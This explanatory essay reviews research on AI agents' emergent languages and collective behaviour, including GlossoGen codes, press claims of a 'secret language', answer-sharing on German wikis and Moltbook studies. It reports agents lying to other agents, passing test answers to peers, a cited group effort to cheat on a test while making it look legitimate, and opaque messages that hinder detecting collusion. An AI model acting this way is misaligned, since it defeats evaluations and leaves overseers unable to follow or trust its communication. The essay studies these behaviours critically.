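The agents in Emergence's towns invented expressions without being rewarded for it. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, supported experiments that pressured agents to be brief, to see how far their language would move from English. Its *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, the software for these experiments, with a story about a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours. The Veyru falls dangerously ill while visiting Earth. A stranger can see its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and a doctor on the phone knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, so they need to use as few words as possible.

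Each agent has information that the other needs, as in a hidden-profile problem. The task also repeats, so a shorthand they settle on in one rescue is useful in the next.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that agents facing this task developed new languages that people couldn't understand. The languages were compositional, meaning that the meaning of a message came from the meanings of its parts. They were also morphologically productive, so agents could build new words out of existing pieces. To take an invented example, if "zu" means green, "ki" means humming and "-o" means getting stronger, the stranger could report "zuo" or "kio" the first time either symptom appears, and the doctor would understand. A list of abbreviations wouldn't allow this, because it covers only what the agents have already named.

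Three conditions were essential for a new language to develop:

- pressure to communicate efficiently
- strong models
- a "postmortem" stage, in which the agents could agree on conventions

These codes are quite different from the words in a naming game, where agents never discuss their choices, because GlossoGen's agents could use the postmortem to discuss how to communicate. An operator can make such codes less likely by not penalizing longer messages and by giving agents no chance to agree on a code.

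Preventing a code may be much easier than removing it, though. New agents actively learned an existing language from seeing it used, without a postmortem. Weaker models could learn a language they couldn't have started. One strong team could therefore pass a code to many weaker agents, and the code could outlast every agent that helped invent it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. They are right to claim only potential, because passing on a language shows that newcomers can inherit it, and cumulative evolution also requires that they improve it. One could test for improvement by replacing the agents one at a time and checking whether later teams save more patients, or describe symptoms that the founders' code couldn't express.

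### The "secret language" in the headlines

Press reports on the second Emergence study went further than the evidence. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is one example, and the headline of Fernández de Lis's article has the agents inventing a language "to shut humans out". Baronchelli, who has studied shared vocabularies for twenty years, objects that nobody has shown that these agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations deliberately. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon without a clear referent. The published examples fall roughly into these groups:

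| What makes the message hard to read | Example | What a human reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | "clean null" | a definition, or the messages in which the term first appeared |
| Shared metaphor | "the ledger remembers" | some knowledge of the town and its history |
| Jargon without a clear referent | "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" | possibly nothing would help |

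Even the last example contains meaningful terms, such as demurrage, a charge on money that people hold instead of spending, but the combination makes no sense. The agents may not have had a precise meaning in mind, and the next agent could still write a fluent reply. If so, the danger is that agents and people will mistake empty jargon for information, not that agents are using a secret code to share information outsiders can't read.

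The two are not always easy to tell apart. In the first study, the agents in the mixed town promised in their letter to Lux that a fourth member would improve the group's "Byzantine fault tolerance". A well-known result in computer science is that a group needs at least four members to be sure of reaching agreement when one of them may be lying. A reader who doesn't know the result would count the sentence as opaque jargon, and one who does would still have to ask whether the agents were running any procedure it applies to.

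The share of messages that researchers couldn't understand also varied by town. According to Fernández de Lis, it approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% with DeepSeek, but stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment with Qwen and Mistral. If "the ledger remembers" did come from the Mistral town, the study's most famous phrase came from a town where people could read nearly everything. A town can have many new phrases but few unreadable messages.

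The share of messages counted as unreadable also depends on who reads them. A stranger couldn't follow much of the group chat of a hospital ward or a trading desk, even though the staff aren't using a secret language. Researchers could give the same readers a chat log from a human team after 16 days of work, to see how much of the 55% is specific to AI agents.

Secrecy would also require that agents write less clearly because people are watching. An experimenter could tell agents in some towns that people read every message and agents in others that nobody does, then compare how readable the messages are. The experimenter could also check whether agents become harder to follow when they discuss something the rules forbid. Agents did deceive in the first study, but the cases that Akkil and colleagues confirmed were mostly lies to other agents, such as claiming to have no credits left. The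 researchers could detect these lies because the messages were in plain English.

Unreadable messages can still cause problems. SmarterArticles quotes Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, as saying that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them. According to Schmidt Sciences, unreadable messages make it harder for people to notice collusion or cheating, find out where a wrong answer came from, and take over from an agent in the middle of a job. These problems arise whether or not the agents meant to be obscure.

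### What one run of a town can establish

Each town in the second study ran once. Baronchelli concludes that the study shows these forms of shared language can arise, but leaves open how reliably they recur. One town whose agents adopt a phrase nobody gave them is enough to show that this happens, and researchers can use the logs to trace the order in which the agents adopted it. A single collapse likewise shows that a set of rules does not guarantee survival.

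One town per model is weak evidence for ranking the models, though press coverage can easily be read as a ranking. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), Fortune's article on the first study, had a headline that called Claude the safest and said Grok committed 180 crimes before going extinct. Suppose a model's towns collapse with some fixed probability. At the usual 5% level, one collapse in one run rules out only probabilities below 5%, and one survival rules out only probabilities above 95%. If one model's town collapses and another's survives, both models could therefore have the same risk of collapse, anywhere between 5% and 95%.

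Even with thousands of messages and votes, a town is close to a single observation, as is any group whose members talk to and influence one another. If one agent happens to start writing in riddles and nine others imitate it, that one chance event may make half the town's messages unreadable.

If the differences between models are as large as they look, a few more runs should be enough to settle whether they are real. Suppose every town of one model collapsed and every town of another survived. If the model made no difference, a split this clean, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten with three towns per model and one time in 35 with four.

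Akkil and colleagues ran each of their five set-ups several times. They report that the numbers varied between runs but each town's overall behaviour was consistent. Their figures show one representative run of each set-up. This is better evidence that the model affects how a town behaves than anything in the second study, though a reader would want to see the outcome of every run before relying on it. The two studies also agree in places. A Grok town collapsed on about the fourth day in both, although they used different versions of the model. If luck had decided which of the eight towns in the second study collapsed first, the Grok town would have had a one-in-eight chance of being first. Gemini agents wrote dense philosophical exchanges in the first study and the most opaque messages in the second.

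So the model probably matters, but it is much less clear why. The second study compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, so a gap between those towns could come from the models' sizes as easily as from how the two companies train them. A model may also do badly because it handles the town's tools poorly, as the GPT-5-mini agents may have done. Testing a large and a small model from each company, with several towns per model, would begin to separate these explanations.

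Akkil and colleagues found that agents behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran the same model, and they argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it. Plenty of laboratory evidence on conformity is consistent with this. But a mixed town contains only a few agents of each model, and their behaviour also depends on their roles and on which of their neighbours die first. Downes's summary of a Northeastern University news report says that slang developed less where models were mixed, yet "cold read", from the mixed town, had more uses than either "clean null" or "name-first". The second study had only one mixed town, so it can't show whether mixing models suppresses slang or that particular town just had less of it.

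## Agents meeting on public websites

Experimenters built the simulated towns and chose their rules, but no experimenter sets up the meetings between agents on public websites. Researchers can study only the posts and edits that remain. These records are the best evidence of what agents do outside experiments. However, researchers can't rerun the meetings with one condition changed, so it is harder to tell what caused the behaviour.

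### A wiki used to pass on answers

In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent was taking a timed test with five or six rounds. It had to find a number on a public statistics site, then wait 10 to 90 minutes for a variation of the same question. Many agents took the same test at slightly different times, so an agent on the fourth question could write down the earlier questions and answers for agents still on the second. Nobody had asked them to help each other. Four independent researchers published the record in September. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

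De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* to study how the agents' choices depended on what they could see. Without the human accounts, the record contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. Many of those usernames belonged to agents that only posted links, so the study covers the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit on a page about the test's questions. Those usernames account for 5,929 edits, nearly all made in one week in June.

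An agent had two places to look: the page it was about to edit, which showed what earlier agents had written there, and a feed of the latest edits across the whole wiki, newest first. There was no directory of pages, and few pages linked to each other. The agents remembered nothing from one run of the test to the next, and the typical username was active for about two hours. Pages typically lasted about fifteen days before a volunteer moderator deleted them, so anything that one batch of agents passed on to the next had to be on a page.

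### Where agents wrote and what they called themselves

When agents wrote on a page that was new to them, they mostly chose one that was prominent in the feed. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, an agent picked it about a fifth of the time. The number of earlier authors mattered much less. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, agents chose a page with ten lines in the feed about eight times as often as a page with one line. Among equally visible pages, having more authors made little difference beyond the first few.

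This habit alone could produce a few crowded pages and many quiet ones. In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent opens a new page 26% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page. This puts the page back at the top of the feed and makes the next agent more likely to pick it. At least ten usernames wrote on 8.4% of the simulated pages, compared with 9.7% of pages on the real wiki. The simulated agents choose pages without regard to their content, so a page could become crowded without being especially useful.

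The agents also chose usernames on the wiki, which they built from a small stock of parts, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 parts, of which only 256 are different. If two in ten of the latest names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The last 30 names predicted a newcomer's choice well, and including the 30 before those improved the prediction little. A model in which agents copy parts from recent names, and invent a new part 7% of the time, reproduces how often each part occurs. Similar models reproduce the turnover of human first names.

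### Why each page had its own style

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. Let A be one of the two forms and B the other. The probability that an agent writes A is

P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

Here ρ is A's share of the earlier uses on the page or, if the page contains neither form, of the last 30 uses on the wiki. The number a is the probability of writing A when only B is in view, and b is the probability of writing B when only A is in view. Together, a and b measure how often agents follow their own habits instead of copying.

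Suppose a = 0.05, b = 0.04 and 80% of the uses on a page are A. Then P = 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.778, so the next agent has a 77.8% chance of writing A, close to A's 80% share of earlier uses. These values are typical of terms that the agents coined on the wiki, for which a and b add up to 0.09 on average. For habits such as capital letters and commas in large numbers, they add up to 0.28, because a model has its own way of writing those.

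The formula gives the first writer strong influence. If the first agent on a page writes A, the second sees only A and writes it with probability 0.96. If all later agents also follow the formula, A will make up 91% of the first 20 uses on average, compared with 12% if the first agent writes B. One page can therefore use almost only A and another almost only B, even though the agents on both follow the same rule. In the long run, the share of A would approach a/(a + b), or 56%, whichever form came first, but very slowly. After 1,000 uses, a page that began with A would still average 80% A. Habits weaken the effect. With a and b at 0.14 each, the averages after 20 uses are 74% and 26%.

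On the real wiki, two uses from the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two from different pages. A simulation using the formula gives a difference of 15 points. When the majority on the page differed from the majority in the feed, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that such a population is easy to steer, because anyone who writes on a page early can set its conventions. P rises linearly with ρ, so a large majority has no extra influence, and an outsider doesn't need to reach a tipping point, as a committed minority does in the majority-following model. It would be more worrying if early writers could steer which answer agents accept as right than whether they write "R4" or "#4", but the study measured only wording. Agents can check an answer against a statistics site, so they may copy answers less readily than terms.

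### Copying, shared tasks and repeated edits

The record doesn't show what the agents read. De Marzo and colleagues reconstructed what was visible and found that it predicted what the agents wrote. This is weaker evidence of what the agents read than a browsing log would be.

A shared task could also produce some of the same patterns without copying. If a fifth of the active agents are working on one question, about a fifth of the recent edits will concern it, and the next agent to arrive has about a one in five chance of needing that page. Agents would then seem to choose pages in proportion to the feed even if each went straight to the page for its own question. Agents could also have chosen similar names without copying. "OECD" became a common part of names on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions, so agents could have taken it from their instructions. The three most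 common parts, "Open", "AI" and "Agent", are obvious choices for agents made by OpenAI. The wording results are better evidence of copying, because a question about statistics gives an agent no reason to prefer "R4" to "#4".

Usernames don't always match agents one to one either, since an agent could change its name and several agents could share one. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at the first choice under each username and argue that renaming can only weaken the effects they measured, but it could also strengthen them. An agent that took a new name and repeated its own wording on the same page would look like a newcomer copying another agent.

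*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily an analyst can misread this record. Its first test found highly significant coordination, but only because the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. In the corrected test, different agents made 88.55% of the pairs of edits that fell on the same page within 24 hours. Shuffling the usernames at random produced an even higher share, because two edits picked at random from 606 agents rarely have the same author, so the agents were more likely than chance to follow up their own edits. Some of the uniformity within pages in the copying study may therefore come from single agents repeating themselves. The agents did still cooperate, since 31.6% of edits contained the vocabulary of messages between agents.

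An experiment can separate these explanations. In *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), copies of a model took a quiz with a shared wiki and a rule against sharing answers. Copies of Gemma 3 27B posted their answers 20% of the time when they played in pairs. When the researchers first showed them a busy page from a game with 64 copies, the rate rose to 63%. The page must have caused the increase, because nothing else had changed. But Gemma was the only one of five models that posted more in larger groups, so the effect may not be general.

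Copying may explain the form of the messages on the German wiki, but it doesn't explain why the agents helped each other at all. An agent gained nothing by posting an answer it had already submitted. The agents may have helped because they were trained to be helpful, or because they saw other agents' notes. Helping peers can still be bad behaviour, and here the shared answers defeated the purpose of the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how many OpenAI agents joined a group effort in July 2026 to cheat on another test, partly to help their peers. Their attempts to make the cheating look legitimate suggest that they recognised it as wrong.

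It is hard to say how common such meetings are. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of the finds consist of a few posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed.

### Moltbook and the people behind its accounts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents post in communities, called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. A person sets up each agent and writes its instructions. Software called OpenClaw prompts the agent to read and post at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more.

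Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, and the site became world news. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts the discoveries that discredited this impression. A security company found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Journalists found that a security hole had let people post directly under any agent's name.

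Li estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that acts on its own schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent prompted by a person can post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and intervals of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

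These shares are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time would score about 0.87, so Li's method would not count it as autonomous even if no person ever intervened. The method would also count human-written text as autonomous if a person used a script to post it at regular times.

Li checked the method using a 44-hour Moltbook outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, though an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts.

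Li also traced six of the phenomena that made the site famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four started with irregular accounts, one came from the platform's own suggestions to agents, and one was mixed. Stories about a new religion are therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

### Crowds that look human from a distance

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook until October 2026, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. The researchers argue that people could not have directed so many interactions one by one. But volume is weak evidence of autonomy, because simple scripts can also post in bulk. The researchers excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which contained about half of all the stored comments.

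Many statistics of the remaining activity resemble those of human forums. Most posts attract little attention and a few attract a great deal. New comments also tail off as a post ages, roughly as they do on Twitter. But these patterns don't show that agents socialise as people do. In the wiki simulation, agents that picked recent edits at random also crowded onto a few pages, and Moltbook can rank posts by votes, which concentrates attention on the top-ranked posts.

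The differences from human forums are more informative. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many (10^0.79). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, the age of a post or contentious content could explain this, and none did. Moltbook discussions also get wider without getting deeper as they grow. In those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically has three levels, however many comments there are.

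The number of agents active on the site each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Results from the first weeks, including Li's, may not apply to the smaller group that stayed.

### One-way comments and easy agreement

In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create communities. They looked at patterns of who commented on whom within groups of three accounts. It was more common on Moltbook than on Reddit for one account to comment on two others and get no response from either. Nearly all the other patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which two accounts comment on each other's posts.

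The agents' software may explain much of the weak reciprocity. An agent that wakes every few hours, reads whatever is at the top of the feed and comments on it will seldom return to an old conversation unless its instructions tell it to. People on Reddit could go back and look for replies whenever they liked. Weak reciprocity is therefore not good evidence that language models can't hold a conversation or don't tend to, and they do hold conversations in the laboratory when the program keeps passing them each other's messages.

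Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for people. They defined gossip as talk that judges someone who isn't part of the conversation, and had a language model look for it in 1,500 random posts from each site. On PTT, 13.8% of the posts were gossip, not counting talk about human celebrities. On Moltbook, 2.3% were, or 5.3% when automated posts about digital tokens were excluded. Gossip was therefore 2.6 to 6 times as common on PTT, depending on whether those automated posts are counted.

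The responses to gossip differed more clearly:

| Response to a piece of gossip | PTT | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply disputes it | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| At least one reply disputes it | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Nobody disputes it after a first reply that agrees | 44.7% | 83.6% |

PTT threads are longer, which gives people more chances to disagree, but the gap remained when Hua and colleagues compared the same number of replies from each thread. After they corrected for the language model's coding errors, using samples that two people had labelled, disputes were between 1.5 and 3.6 times as common in PTT threads as in Moltbook threads. The Moltbook figures cover only 61 threads, and the two sites differ in language and subject. Nearly all the human gossip about partners, friends and colleagues came from one board about relationships, while the agents mostly judged other agents.

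Hua and colleagues describe consensus on Moltbook as locking in after the first agreement, which would be an echo effect if earlier replies discouraged dissent. But the first reply disputed the gossip in only 6.6% of Moltbook threads, when no other agent had yet agreed with it. Sycophancy towards the post's author could produce that result by itself, and may be a simpler explanation for much of the gap in the table. To measure the pressure from other agents, an experimenter could show a model the same gossip with no replies, with three replies that agree, and with three on another subject, and compare how often it objects.

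### Adapting to a community or joining one that fits

Members of an online community may write alike because they picked up the style after joining, or because they joined a community that already suited them. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by using a text-comparison model to score the similarity of 377,018 posts in 42 Moltbook communities. Posts became significantly more alike over time in 12 communities and less alike in eight. The communities' vocabularies also became more different from one another.

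A community can become more uniform without any member changing its style. Suppose six of its ten agents write in the usual style. If newcomers who already write that way replace three of the other four, the share rises from 60% to 90%.

Li, Han and colleagues give three pieces of evidence for this kind of sorting. First, agents active in at least ten of the weeks studied did not become significantly more alike in any of the communities that converged overall. Second, newcomers' first posts were more similar to the community they joined (0.47 on average) than to another community picked at random (0.34). Third, agents whose posts were closer to the community's usual content stayed longer, though only by about two days (3.69 weeks against 3.40).

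The results for long-standing members are evidence against gradual adaptation, which should have affected them most. They are weaker evidence about immediate adaptation. On the wiki, agents matched the page the first time they used a term, because they could read it before writing. Agents on Moltbook can likewise read a community's posts before contributing, so a first post that fits well may come from an agent that chose a suitable community or from one that copied what it had just read.

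The topic also matters, since a first post in a community about a digital currency will probably be about that currency. Li, Han and colleagues found that the agents' public profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in fit. First posts were also closer to the community than the profiles were. The researchers take this as evidence of attraction beyond what a profile reveals, but immediate copying would have the same effect. The profiles also leave out the agents' private instructions, so the fit could come from an owner's choice, such as telling an agent to post about trading.

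Di Ciocco and colleagues tested sorting in a different way. They grouped communities that shared many commenters and measured how similar the communities in each group were in topic. On Reddit the average similarity was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when they shuffled the communities at random. On Moltbook it was 0.426, compared with 0.347. Agents seem to move between related communities, but much less consistently than people did, so any sorting by interest is probably weaker than on Reddit.

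The two studies also disagree about whether Moltbook's communities are becoming more distinct. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that they became less distinct, particularly towards the end of July. Both findings could be right. Li, Han and colleagues counted words in whole posts from active communities during the site's first months, while Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the meaning of titles from a wider range of communities over a longer period. Communities can develop different jargon while their subjects become more alike.

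Other evidence on adaptation is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in Moltbook hardly changed how agents wrote, and that votes and direct interaction had little effect. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that attracted upvotes. Whether agents adapt may depend on what their software puts in their prompts. Li, Han and colleagues note that Moltbook agents don't appear to have a lasting memory of their experiences. An agent without one could copy the posts in its prompt every time it writes and still show no change after three months.

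To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give many copies of one agent the same instructions and randomly assign each to one of two communities that discuss the same subject in different styles. Since the copies wouldn't choose where to go, any difference in their first posts would come from immediate copying. A difference that appeared only by the twentieth post would point to gradual adaptation. If the copies wrote alike throughout, sorting would be the better explanation for the communities' distinct styles.
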